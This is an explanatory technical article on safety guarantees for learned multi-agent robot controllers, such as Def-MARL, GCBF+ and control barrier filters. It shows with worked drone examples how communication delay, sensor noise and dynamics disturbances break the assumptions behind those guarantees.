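# How communication delays, measurement noise and dynamics disturbances affect safe multi-agent control policies

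## What is a safe multi-agent policy, and what can go wrong between simulation and the real world?

In robotics, a multi-agent system is a group of machines, called agents, that share a space while each controls its own motion, such as drones crossing a hall, robots carrying goods through a warehouse, or cars meeting at a junction. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action, such as a change of speed or direction. The policy is often a neural network that engineers train by reinforcement learning, in which a simulator runs the task many times and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that did well. The policy is safe if the agents that follow it never collide or break any other limit that the designers have set on their motion.

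Policies are usually trained under idealised conditions. In a simulator, an agent can read its neighbour's exact current position, and a braking drone slows down exactly as the equations prescribe. In the real world, radio messages arrive late or get lost, sensors make errors and wind disturbs the drone's motion. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) reports that policies trained under idealised, synchronous conditions often perform markedly worse when messages are late or missing, because the agents act on outdated information. This finding concerns performance in general, and whether the agents also start to collide depends on how "safe" was defined.

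### Agents, observations and messages

For five drones that have to cross the same hall, the joint state x contains every drone's position and velocity. Each drone knows only part of x, because it observes only what lies within some radius and exchanges messages only with the drones in range. These are its neighbours, and they change as the drones move. A graph neural network suits this arrangement because the same network can combine information from any number of neighbours.

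In their survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a team centralised if one node gathers all the data and decides for everyone, decentralised if each agent decides from its own sensors without communicating, and distributed if agents also use messages from one another. They note that the literature uses "decentralised" and "distributed" interchangeably, so a paper's label doesn't reliably show whether its robots depend on communication.

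Many learned policies are produced by centralised training with distributed execution. The training algorithm uses the joint state, which is available in the simulator, and each agent then runs its policy on local information alone. For example, in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated agents using components that had access to the joint state. The finished policy took in only the agents and obstacles within about 3 m, needed no messages, and ran unchanged on teams of up to twenty. Such a policy is unaffected by message loss but still vulnerable to sensor errors.

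### What counts as a violation

The safe set is the collection of joint states that break no constraint. Garg and colleagues adopt the definition that a team is safe if it starts in the safe set and stays there at all times. Two drones that must stay at least 0.3 m apart are unsafe by this definition if they are 0.29 m apart for a hundredth of a second.

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker definition of safety. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), bad states have a cost, and the goal is to maximize reward while keeping the average accumulated cost at or below a threshold d. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the flight. With d = 0.1, a policy that crashes on every tenth flight satisfies the constraint. Limiting the average may be sensible for wear or energy use, but it is a strange target for collisions. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph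 Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the training method Def-MARL, therefore defines safety as zero constraint violation.

Setting d to zero in a CMDP achieves the same thing in theory, but training tends to suffer. The popular Lagrangian methods apply a penalty weight to violations and raise it for as long as violations exceed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a threshold of zero, the total violation can never fall below the threshold, so the weight can only increase. Large weights cause large, erratic updates to the network.

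Studies also measure safety differently. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate, the share of agents that remain safe over a whole run, while Gadipudi and colleagues report the share of episodes with any collision. If two of twenty drones touch once, the safety rate is 90%, but the whole episode counts as a failure under the second measure. The gap between the two measures widens as teams grow, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its definition.

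Designers usually add a safety margin, which is extra distance on top of the robots' physical size. A drone that enters this margin violates the safety constraint even if it doesn't hit anything.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

A zero-violation promise covers all future time, yet a controller can only choose the present action. The control barrier function (CBF) connects the two. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it, so its value shows how much room remains. For agents that set their speed directly, h can simply be the gap between two of them minus the required 0.3 m. The controller may then choose only actions for which

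dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is the form that Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, use.

For example, suppose α(h) equals h per second. At a gap of 1.3 m, h is 1 m and the agents may approach each other at up to 1 m/s. At 0.8 m they may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.3 m they may not approach at all. The permitted closing speed falls with h, so h can approach zero without crossing it. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, including that the controller responds to the state without sudden jumps.

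The condition also drives the system back toward the safe set if something knocks it out. Outside the set, h is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the controller has to make h rise. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) describes this return to the set as a source of robustness.

A safety filter applies the condition to a policy that may know nothing about it. The policy proposes an action u_nom, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

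minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the available actions u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If a proposed action already meets the condition, the robot executes it unchanged. Otherwise, the robot executes the nearest action that does. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does in many robot models, finding that action is a quadratic program that a computer solves in milliseconds or less. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a remotely accessible testbed for robot swarms that keeps users' commands within such constraints. In one experiment, ten small robots swapped positions with the filter active.

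In a team, every pair of robots adds a constraint, so twenty robots have 190. Gadipudi and colleagues found that solving the joint problem took 0.3 ms for three agents and 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of their 50 ms control period, excluding the time needed to collect every agent's state in one place. They therefore wanted a policy that could work without the filter after training. A policy they trained behind the filter with a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of simulated episodes when the filter was removed, because the filter had corrected bad actions during training, so the policy never learned from their consequences. When they also trained the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states, the versions with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes.

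The other way to avoid a central computer is to divide each constraint between the two robots it involves. Wang and colleagues do this in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, so the more agile robot gets the larger share. Each robot then solves its own small problem, which requires its neighbour's relative position and velocity.

### Two drones head-on

The gap minus 0.3 m is a poor barrier function h for machines that control their acceleration, because it ignores their speed. Two drones 0.4 m apart and closing at 2 m/s still have a positive h, but only 10 cm in which to stop. Wang and colleagues include the braking distance in the barrier.

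Two identical drones fly straight at each other at 1 m/s each. Each can brake at 2 m/s², and they must stay 0.3 m apart. (The numbers are illustrative: they make the arithmetic easy and describe no particular aircraft.) A drone's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking:

1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m

and stopping takes half a second. Both drones use up that distance, so both must start braking when the gap is

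0.3 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.8 m.

The condition of Wang and colleagues gives the same answer from the point of view of the pair. The drones close at 2 m/s and can brake at a combined 4 m/s², which takes 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 m on top of the required 0.3 m. Their barrier for this case is

h = √(2 × 4 × (gap − 0.3)) − closing speed

and at 0.8 m it is exactly zero. Working out dh/dt at that point shows that the filter must then demand the full 2 m/s² from each drone.

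The drones must start braking by the time the gap shrinks to 0.8 m, but a filter may well intervene earlier. How much earlier depends on α, which Wang and colleagues set to γh³, where γ is an adjustable constant. At a gap of 1.3 m and the same speeds, γ = 1 already requires each drone to brake at about 1.1 m/s² if they share the braking equally, while γ = 5 requires no braking yet. Raising γ therefore lets the drones keep their speed for longer and fly closer to the limit.

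The 0.8 m also depends on both drones braking. If only one brakes, it stops after 0.25 m and the other flies into it. The distance also assumes that each drone's measurement of the gap is accurate and current, and that each drone decelerates at the full 2 m/s² when it brakes.

### Disturbance, noise and delay

Each of those assumptions corresponds to a term missing from the ideal equations. In the ideal model the next joint state follows exactly from the present state and the agents' actions: x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where k counts control steps. A dynamics disturbance w is whatever the model leaves out:

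x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w

Dynamics disturbances include wind, worn motors and modelling error. Some change from moment to moment, while others have the same effect every time, such as a weak battery that makes a drone always brake at 1.8 m/s².

Measurement noise leaves the motion itself alone and corrupts the agent's picture of it. If O(x) is what a perfect sensor would deliver in state x, the policy actually receives

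O(x) + v

where v is the error of the sensors or of the software that estimates positions from them. Here too it matters whether the error scatters or persists. Averaging several readings helps against scatter and does nothing about a camera mounted slightly askew.

With a communication delay d, agent i has to work with

x_j(t − d)

in place of its neighbour's present state x_j(t). The information was correct once. How wrong it is now depends on what the neighbour has done since: a delay costs nothing while the neighbour hovers and a good deal when it swerves.

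An agent's data about a neighbour keeps ageing between messages, so the delay of a single message understates how old that data can get. Ballotta and Talak therefore use the age of information, which measures how old the newest data about a neighbour is and so accounts for both delay and message loss. Suppose each drone sends its state every 0.1 s and every message takes 0.1 s to arrive. The age is 0.1 s just after a message arrives and climbs to 0.2 s just before the next. If one message is lost, the age reaches 0.3 s.

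Delays can arise outside the radio link, and where they arise affects what an agent can do about them. With a sensing delay, the agent's own measurements, possibly including those of its position, are old by the time it uses them. With an actuation delay, the measurements are current but the command takes effect late. The agent knows its own state and the commands it has already issued, so it can calculate where it will be when the next command takes effect. A message delay is harder to compensate for, because the agent doesn't know what another agent did in the meantime. Ballotta and Talak stress that earlier work on barrier functions had mostly dealt with delays at the actuators or within the dynamics, and assumed that the current state was known.

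### Random, bounded and adversarial errors

Researchers make three quite different assumptions about how large w, v and d can be, and the assumption determines what kind of guarantee is available.

Some papers treat the error as random. For example, *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) simulates teams of 20 to 100 robots in which each message is lost with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. If losses are independent, the chance of losing five messages in a row is about 0.03% at the lowest setting and almost 8% at the highest. Such a model guarantees no fixed limit on the age of information, so by itself it can support estimates of how often things go wrong, but not a promise that they never will.

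Others assume bounds on the disturbances, such as a maximum wind force or message age. The designer then checks the worst case within those bounds, and the guarantee holds as long as the bounds do. This guarantee is often slightly weaker than the original. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set. Gadipudi and colleagues prove something similar for agents that set their velocity directly, where the error comes from an imperfect policy. If α(h) = γh for a constant gain γ, and the policy misses the CBF condition by at most ε, then h never falls below −ε/γ. With a gain of 1 per second and a shortfall of 0.05 m/s, the agents intrude on the safety distance by at most 5 cm, however long they fly, so a 5 cm margin is enough to compensate.

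Worst-case analysis can also require a great deal of computation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes which states remain safe under the worst permitted disturbance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to Garg and colleagues, researchers therefore apply it to pairs of agents, and safety for every pair does not guarantee safety for the team.

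An adversary who compromises a robot can make it report any position, so the error in the reported position has no bound. The adversary can also time false reports to do the most damage. Keeping extra distance between robots therefore offers little protection. The defences that Garg and colleagues list come largely from fault detection and network security, such as consensus algorithms that keep working while a minority of the agents is compromised.

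## Where do the safety guarantees rely on perfect conditions?

Most safety guarantees for learned multi-agent controllers apply to ideal equations in which the disturbance w, the measurement error v and the delay are all zero. This assumption is often built into the notation, where x, the state of the team, stands both for where the drones are and for the data each drone has about the others. Methods differ in which step of the proof requires the two to match, and in what happens when they don't.

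### Limits on the average cost

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are two algorithms from 2021 that train teams of agents within a CMDP, whose limit on the average cost is

E[c(x₀) + c(x₁) + c(x₂) + …] ≤ threshold

where c is the cost of a state and E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. MAPPO-Lagrangian enforces the limit with a penalty weight. MACPO instead restricts each update to policies close to the current one, because data from the current policy still give a fair estimate of what those will cost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, credit both algorithms with theoretical guarantees that the reward improves and the constraint holds.

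The safety constraint in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps an expected value, which is an average over possible runs, below a threshold. The next state in a CMDP may depend on chance, so engineers can include gusts, sensor errors and lost messages in the simulator, and the average then accounts for them. The guarantee can therefore cover imperfect conditions, including delayed messages, but only if the real world produces the same distribution of runs as the simulator. If a team trained with instant messages keeps its average below the threshold, that doesn't show the average will stay there when messages are 0.1 s old, because the same policy then produces different runs.

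Even in the simulator, these methods have trouble when the threshold is zero. Zhang and colleagues used the official implementation of MAPPO-Lagrangian as a baseline for Def-MARL. Its penalty weight changes so slowly that the starting value largely decides the outcome, so they tried starting values of 1 and 5. Teams trained with 1 generally did their tasks well but often broke the safety constraint, while those trained with 5 were safer but did the tasks badly. When three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, the team with the lower starting weight left one agent behind, and the team with the higher one ignored the goals altogether. The comparison omits MACPO, which had performed similarly in earlier tests and took much longer to train.

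### Def-MARL: a budget instead of a penalty

Def-MARL replaces the penalty weight with a budget for the cost of the task. Let J(π) be the total task cost under policy π, for example the drones' distances to their goals, added up over time. Let h(π) be the worst constraint violation during the run. The sign is the reverse of the one for barrier functions, so here a positive h means that the agents broke the constraint. The problem is to

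minimise J(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0.

Def-MARL introduces a number z as an upper bound on the cost and looks for the smallest bound that a safe policy can meet:

minimise z subject to min over π of max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0.

This is the epigraph form, named after the region on and above a function's graph. The maximum is at most zero only if the policy is safe and stays within the budget.

Suppose two drones have three ways of passing each other (the numbers are again illustrative). Flying straight has a cost of 4 and violates the safety distance by 0.2. A small detour has a cost of 5 and leaves 0.1 to spare, so its h is −0.1. Waiting has a cost of 9 and leaves 0.5 to spare. With a budget of z = 4, flying straight scores max(0.2, 0) = 0.2, the detour scores max(−0.1, 1) = 1, and waiting scores max(−0.5, 5) = 5. All three scores are above zero, so no safe manoeuvre fits the budget. At z = 5 the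 detour scores exactly zero, which makes 5 the smallest feasible budget. At z = 10 waiting has the lowest score, −0.5 compared with −0.1 for the detour, so a larger budget makes the team more cautious.

This form also makes training more stable. The budget z is only subtracted from the cost, so a large z doesn't cause large updates the way a large penalty weight does.

During training, the algorithm solves the inner problem, the minimisation over π, for many budgets at once. Each simulated run starts from a random state with a random z, and the policy network receives z as an additional input. The budget shrinks as the agents use it up: after a step that costs l, it is z − l. Two further networks learn to predict what a state will lead to. One predicts the remaining task cost for the whole team and is needed only in training. The other predicts the constraint value of each agent i,

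V_i = max over all future steps k of h_i(o_i(k))

where o_i(k) is what agent i observes at step k, including the data from its neighbours. V_i is thus the worst violation that agent i will ever experience if everyone keeps following the policy. If it is zero or negative, the agent stays safe.

No simulated run lasts forever, so the network can't learn V_i by waiting for the worst to happen. It learns from a recursion instead:

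V(now) = max{h(now), V(next step)}.

The worst violation from now on is either the current one or the worst from the next step on, so each simulated step provides a training example.

During operation, each agent runs a one-dimensional search at every control step for the smallest z_i at which its predicted V_i is no greater than zero. In the theory, agents that can communicate then exchange these values and all adopt the largest. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the same z as a central computer would, provided that no two values of z lead to the same cost. They left out the exchange in their main experiments. In a separate comparison on six tasks with three agents, the safety rates with and without it differed by at most 1.1 percentage points, which is within the spread between runs. Without the exchange, however, the proof that the team finds the lowest-cost safe behaviour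 may no longer apply.

The simulations covered eight tasks in two simulators. In the six three-agent tasks, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe without the exchange. This was about as many as with the most cautious baselines, and task costs were much lower. All eight tasks used the same training settings, whereas no single setting of the penalty or Lagrangian baselines did well on all of them.

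### Why the constraint value depends on perfect data

Def-MARL's equations do not account for error in the constraint value, which is a forecast. They define the observation o_i as an exact function of the current joint state, and the equation for the next state has no disturbance term. They also assume that every other agent follows the trained policy using equally exact data.

Delayed or inaccurate data can make the head-on drones in the earlier example appear safer than they are. Each flies at 1 m/s, and they have to start braking at a gap of 0.8 m. If h is the required 0.3 m minus the gap and the policy is to brake fully from now on, the constraint value at a true gap of 0.8 m is exactly zero. If each drone's data about the other are 0.1 s old, the other drone appears 0.1 m further away than it is. The network then receives a gap of 0.9 m and returns −0.1 m, which wrongly indicates that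 the drones have 0.1 m to spare. A distance sensor that overestimates the gap by 0.1 m has the same effect.

A disturbance makes the forecast wrong even when the input is correct. If both drones can brake at only 1.8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², they need almost 0.56 m to stop instead of 0.5 m. Starting from a correctly measured gap of 0.8 m, they end up almost 6 cm closer than the safety distance allows, but the network still returns zero.

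In Def-MARL, such an error does harm in a second way, because the agent also uses the forecast to choose its cost budget, z. If the forecast is too optimistic, a smaller z passes the safety test, and the policy then puts reducing cost ahead of safety. A forecast that is too pessimistic only slows the team down.

Training the network on late data would only partly help. The recursion works because the present state and the remaining budget contain everything that matters for the future, and a late message lacks some of this information. A neighbour that was flying straight 0.1 s ago may have braked or turned since then. The message is the same in both cases, so no function of that message alone can return the correct worst violation for both. The agent would need to remember earlier data or plan for the worst neighbour behaviour consistent with the message. The original method already has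 a mild form of this problem, since an agent beyond communication range is missing from the current o_i but can fly into range later.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not consider noise, disturbances in the dynamics, or communication delays between agents" and leave all three to future work. Their paper therefore provides no evidence on how quickly safety declines when they are present.

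### Learned barrier functions

A barrier function certifies safety by a condition on the present moment, so it needs no forecast in operation. Such a function is hard to find, especially for agents with complicated dynamics and limited acceleration. Two earlier methods from the same group at MIT train a graph neural network as the barrier function. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) introduced the first, GCBF. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) revised the training and strengthened the theorem. From here on, a positive h again means safe.

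Each agent i has its own value h_i, which depends on its state and on the states of its neighbours. The barrier condition dh_i/dt ≥ −α(h_i) then has to hold for every agent. In GCBF+ the left-hand side is

dh_i/dt = Σ_j (∂h_i/∂x_j) · (f(x_j) + g(x_j)u_j)

where the sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. All the perfect conditions are in this line. It contains x_j, the state a neighbour is in now. It contains f and g, the equations of motion, which are exact and the same for every agent. And it contains u_j, the action the neighbour is taking at this very moment.

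An agent can't know its neighbour's action u_j unless the neighbour sends it. The 2023 paper points out that a safety filter based on this condition is not distributed, because each agent's constraint contains the others' actions. The paper's method instead trains a policy network jointly with the barrier. During training, the algorithm can access all the actions, and it adjusts the policy until the condition holds when every agent follows it. Afterwards, each agent needs only its neighbours' states. The 2023 method also had a fallback for unsafe outputs, in which agents exchanged their intended actions over several rounds of messages. GCBF+ does not need this step.

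The drawback is that each agent's safety now also depends on its neighbours' data. If drone j uses an outdated position for drone i, it chooses a different action from the one that training allowed for. Drone i's safety condition can then fail even when its own data is up to date.

Lost messages affect another part of the proof. Unlike the 2023 theorem, which covers a team of fixed size, the GCBF+ theorem covers a team of any size with a single barrier function. Neighbours come and go, and h_i could jump whenever one appears, so Zhang and colleagues require a neighbour's influence on h_i to fade smoothly to zero as its distance approaches the sensing radius R. In their tests, the trained networks learned to do this without explicit instruction. With perfect sensing, neighbours can enter or leave the calculation only at distance R, where they have no influence, and the proof relies on this.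 But if the states arrive by radio and the messages stop, a neighbour can vanish from the calculation at close range. The barrier value may then jump up just as the two drones are closing in on each other.

The safety labels used to train the network also depend on the simulator's physics. For agents with limited acceleration, GCBF+ simulates its current policy for 32 steps of 0.03 s, about one second, and labels a state safe if no collision occurs in that time. A state in which a drone can barely stop in time in the simulator is therefore labeled safe, even though the same drone with a weak battery would hit something.

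Zhang and colleagues list several limitations of GCBF+: agents can block one another and fail to reach their goals, nobody can yet prove that the trained network is correct, and the paper covers only agents with identical dynamics. Their list does not include noise or delay.

### Filters built before training

Engineers can also build the safety filter first, then train the agents with it in place. The filter, or shield, can use barrier functions, a model that predicts the next few seconds, or an automaton, which is a finite set of situations with the moves allowed in each. Zhang and colleagues explain in the Def-MARL paper that a filter built before training can guarantee safety during training too. They add that building one takes expert knowledge, more for teams than for single robots, and that programs for constructing shields automatically don't scale well.

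With a handwritten barrier function, the safety guarantee depends on the data that enter the filter, not on how well the policy has learned. For example, if two identical robots each enforce half of a shared constraint, the halves add up to the full condition only if both robots use the same state. Suppose the robots set their speed directly, with h = 1 m and α(h) equal to h per second. The pair may then close at up to 1 m/s, with each robot contributing up to 0.5 m/s. If the second robot uses older data that show h = 1.2 m, its filter allows 0.6 m/s. Together the robots can then close at 1.1 m/s, which exceeds the limit, and neither filter registers a violation.

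Acceleration limits are another part of the exact dynamics. Zhang and colleagues compared GCBF+ with hand-designed filters that ignored these limits. With a permissive setting (α = 1.0), the filters' commands exceeded the agents' acceleration limits, and the safety rate fell. With a strict setting (α = 0.1), the filters were about as safe as GCBF+, but many agents never reached their goals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a barrier that includes the braking distance, in the same form as in the head-on example, and had agents brake as hard as possible whenever the filter found no permissible action. A published theorem guarantees safety for this scheme, but the safety rate was slightly below 100% even though the simulator had no noise, delay or wind. They suspect that the time steps caused the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but the simulated controller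 held each command for 0.03 s, so even perfect data were slightly out of date by the end of a step. In that time, two drones closing at 2 m/s come 6 cm closer.

A filter that looks ahead must also predict how neighbours will move. The same experiments included model predictive control, in which each agent repeatedly plans a short stretch of its path and carries out the first part of that plan. The agents received exact states but no information about one another's plans, so they assumed that their neighbours would keep their current velocity. Success rates dropped sharply as the space became more crowded. The safety rate fell most when agents could change velocity instantly, because the constant-velocity assumption was least accurate then.

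### Errors that remain in a perfect simulator

The theorems for Def-MARL and GCBF+ apply to ideal functions, but training only approximates them. Zhang and colleagues state that Def-MARL's guarantee holds for the optimal value function and policy, but not when training minimises the losses only approximately, as it always does in practice. This approximation error can cause safety violations even without delay, noise or disturbances.

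Zhang and colleagues trained Def-MARL on eight agents and then tested it on larger teams. Each agent had to reach its own goal, and the space grew with the team to keep the density constant. The share of agents that stayed safe for the whole run was 99.8% with 32 agents, 99.6% with 128 and 99.5% with 512. The rate hardly changes, but the number of unsafe agents grows with the team, reaching about 2.6 per run with 512 agents. Runs in this simulator last only 128 steps of 0.03 s, or just under four seconds, whereas the constraint value is supposed to cover all future time.

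The GCBF+ tests were harder. They ran for 4,096 steps, about two minutes at the same step length, and the number of agents rose from 8 to 1,024 in a fixed area, a 128-fold increase in density. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate of over 80% with more than 1,000 agents, so up to about 200 agents could have been unsafe. The tests differ too much in duration and crowding to show whether GCBF+ is safer than Def-MARL. But both methods had safety violations even in simulations with instant data and exact dynamics.

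Def-MARL includes a buffer against approximation error. Its designers make h jump at the edge of the safe set, from −0.5 just inside to +0.5 just outside, so that a moderately inaccurate network still lands on the correct side of zero. In operation, an agent accepts a budget only if the predicted V_i is at most −ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In a task called LINE, three agents spread out evenly between two landmarks:

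| Buffer ξ | Safety rate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The strictest setting removed every observed violation and raised the cost by about a quarter, but this doesn't prove perfect safety. If this test used the same 32 starting positions and three training seeds as the main experiments, it had 96 runs. 96 runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run.

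The buffer ξ corrects for errors in the network's output, but it doesn't add a fixed safety distance in metres, so it may not protect against late data. Suppose the network is perfect, and two drones are about to come 5 cm too close while the old data show them passing with 5 cm to spare. The network evaluates the old data correctly and returns −0.55, which passes the test even at ξ = 0.5. Real networks smooth out the jump in h, so a high ξ probably does keep agents somewhat further apart, but the formula doesn't specify by how much.

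The GCBF+ theorem requires the learned barrier function to satisfy the barrier condition in every joint state, but training checks the condition only in states the simulator visits. When the training loss reaches zero, the condition holds in those states but may still fail in others. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the trained network a candidate barrier function, and they consider a proof for their algorithm difficult, if not impossible. Such a proof would require verifying the neural network for all possible inputs. This problem is NP-complete, and every known general method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

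Successful verification would settle only the question of approximation error. It would show that the condition holds for the model's equations of motion and for current states, so the theorem would still not cover a drone that has a verified barrier function but receives late data.

### Newer methods that drop some assumptions

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 need fewer perfect conditions. The continuous-time version of the epigraph method that Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 does not assume a fixed interval between decisions, so agents may act after 20 ms one time and 50 ms the next. A safety constraint can make the best achievable cost jump between two neighbouring states if only one of them allows a safe path. This is a problem in continuous time because the method trains networks to satisfy a differential equation, and such networks approximate jumps poorly. The additional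 variable z makes the function to be learned continuous.

Their algorithm also determines z during training, so the finished policy doesn't need to search for it at every control step or exchange budgets between agents. It learns the equations of motion from data, so they don't have to be specified by hand. But these equations have the form dx/dt = f(x, u), with no disturbance term, and the agents receive current data at each decision. Irregular decision times change how long an agent keeps to one action, not how old its information was when it chose that action. Learning f from data also does not protect against a drone later behaving differently from the one in training.

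Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* that safe multi-agent methods frequently assume perfect knowledge of the global state. Their safety filter uses only the robot's own laser scanner, which measures distances along 36 beams across the 180° in front of it. The filter calculates where a proposed command would take the robot and draws a safety disc around that point. It accepts the command if the whole disc lies closer to the robot than whatever the beams have hit. Otherwise, it looks for a nearby command that passes, at the same speed or at 80% of it. The learned policy still uses data from neighbours, but the filter doesn't depend on messages.

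With the filter, no robot collided in 100 simulated trials at each of three difficulty settings, while 31% to 45% of trials without it ended in a collision. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of zero collisions, which their argument doesn't fully support. The calculation assumes that the robot moves exactly as its equations prescribe and that the scan is accurate. It also compares the robot's future position with the present positions of the others, who may move in the meantime. Xiao and colleagues also don't prove that one of the alternative commands always passes this check. A hundred trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, and the simulations didn't vary noise or delay. Avoiding collisions also lowered the success rate in larger teams, from 88% with five robots to 68% with eight, because robots waited outside crowded goal areas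 until time ran out.

Other work addresses the remaining assumptions one at a time. Ballotta and Talak design barrier conditions for delayed data, and Gadipudi and colleagues distill a policy that needs no messages. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 method that combines learned barrier functions with an attention mechanism to handle disturbances and changing visibility. The table lists what each method guarantees and the conditions the guarantee requires, leaving aside any robustness the method may show in practice.

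| Method | What the argument promises | Data about others | Dynamics | Timing and messages | Can training error break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Average cost below a threshold | Same kind of errors as in training | May be random, but with the same distribution as in training | Delays count only if the training simulator includes them | Yes |
| Def-MARL | No violation at any time | Exact and current | Deterministic, same as in training | Instant data; exchange of z for the optimality proof | Yes |
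| GCBF, GCBF+ | No violation from a certified starting state | Exact and current | Exact and identical for all agents | Instant data; all agents follow the trained policy; in GCBF+, neighbours vanish only at the sensing radius | Yes |
| Handwritten barrier filter | No violation from a certified starting state | Exact, and the same for both robots of a pair | Exact, including acceleration limits | Instant data and continuous control | No |
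| Continuous-time epigraph method | No violation at any time | Exact and current | Deterministic, but learned from data | Irregular decision times allowed; no delay | Yes |
| Laser-scanner filter | Next position clear of everything in the scan | Accurate scan; others treated as stationary | Exact for the robot itself | No messages needed for the filter | No |

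## What do late messages do to a controller that was safe without them?

When a message arrives late, an agent places its neighbour where it used to be and miscalculates the barrier function h, which measures how much room is left. The error has a simple upper bound. Suppose that the neighbour never moves faster than v, that h changes by at most L for each metre the neighbour moves, and that the data are d seconds old. The neighbour is then within v·d metres of its last known position, so

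computed h − true h ≤ L·v·d.

If h is the gap minus the required 0.3 m, then L is 1, because a neighbour that moves one metre changes the gap by at most one metre. If agents move at up to 1 m/s and the data is 0.1 s old, an agent can overestimate the gap by up to 10 cm.

The error can be larger if the agent receives a relative position, for example from a range sensor, and adds it to its own current position, because the agent's own movement since the measurement then also distorts the result. For two drones flying at each other at 1 m/s each, the error grows to 20 cm.

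Random sensor noise can make a neighbour seem too near in one reading and too far away in the next. Delay causes a more systematic error, because old data make an approaching neighbour seem too far away and a departing one too close. This error is therefore unsafe whenever two agents are heading for a collision.

When agents have to stay within radio range of each other, the danger comes from neighbours that move away. In *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions*, Capelli, Fouad and colleagues (2021) told three small wheeled robots to drive apart and used a barrier function to keep their network connected. The network stayed connected, but its connectivity fell below the threshold that the barrier function was supposed to enforce. In a simulation with ten robots, a delay of 0.1 s produced a similar dip, and without the delay the behaviour was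 close to ideal.

The later the filter steps in, the more of the error turns into a violation. For example, two drones that set their speed directly fly at each other at 1 m/s each and receive each other's positions 0.1 s late. Each filter limits its drone's approach speed to γh/2. With γ = 1 per second, the drones start to slow down while they are still more than 2 m apart. By the time they are close, they hardly move within 0.1 s, so the error almost vanishes and they never break the 0.3 m limit. With γ = 20 per second, each filter still computes h = 0.1 m when the drones reach that limit and h is really zero, so it allows full speed. The drones then come about 6 cm too close before they stop. Both settings would be safe with current data.

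### The two drones with late data

Drones that control their acceleration need more room, because the neighbour's last known speed is out of date as well. In the head-on example, each drone flies at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², and both must start braking at a gap of 0.80 m. Now suppose that a drone's data about the other are 0.1 s old, and that the other may have been accelerating at 2 m/s² since then. It may have covered

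1 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.11 m

and may now be flying at 1.2 m/s. From that speed it needs 1.2² / (2 × 2) = 0.36 m to stop, rather than 0.25 m. The drone must therefore start braking when the apparent gap, measured to the other's old position, is

0.3 + 0.25 + 0.11 + 0.36 = 1.02 m.

In general, data of age d add 2vd + ad² to the distance, where v is the neighbour's last known speed and a is its maximum acceleration. Half of this comes from the outdated position and half from the outdated speed.

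| Age of the data | Apparent gap at which braking must start |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.02 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.28 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.58 m |

A drone that ignores the age of its data brakes when the apparent gap is 0.80 m. If both drones have kept a constant speed, the true gap is 0.70 m, and they stop 0.20 m apart instead of 0.30 m. If the other drone has been accelerating and starts to brake at the same moment, they stop 0.08 m apart.

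Allowing for the worst case can also make the drones brake too early. If the other drone has kept its speed, an apparent gap of 1.02 m is a true gap of 0.92 m, and the drones brake 12 cm earlier than they need to.

### When two agents work from different data

In a team, an agent also relies on its neighbour to help avoid collisions. The two agents usually have data of different ages, so they compute different constraints. If each agent always takes responsibility for half of the constraint it computes, their permitted closing speed is the average of what the two constraints allow, so it is never higher than if both used the more permissive constraint.

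The damage can be greater if the split depends on the situation. Suppose two cars approach a junction at 10 m/s, and the rule is that the nearer car goes first. Car A is 20 m away and car B is 20.5 m away. If each car's data about the other is 0.1 s old, it places the other car 1 m too far back. A places B at 21.5 m and B places A at 21 m, so each concludes that it is nearer and both enter the junction.

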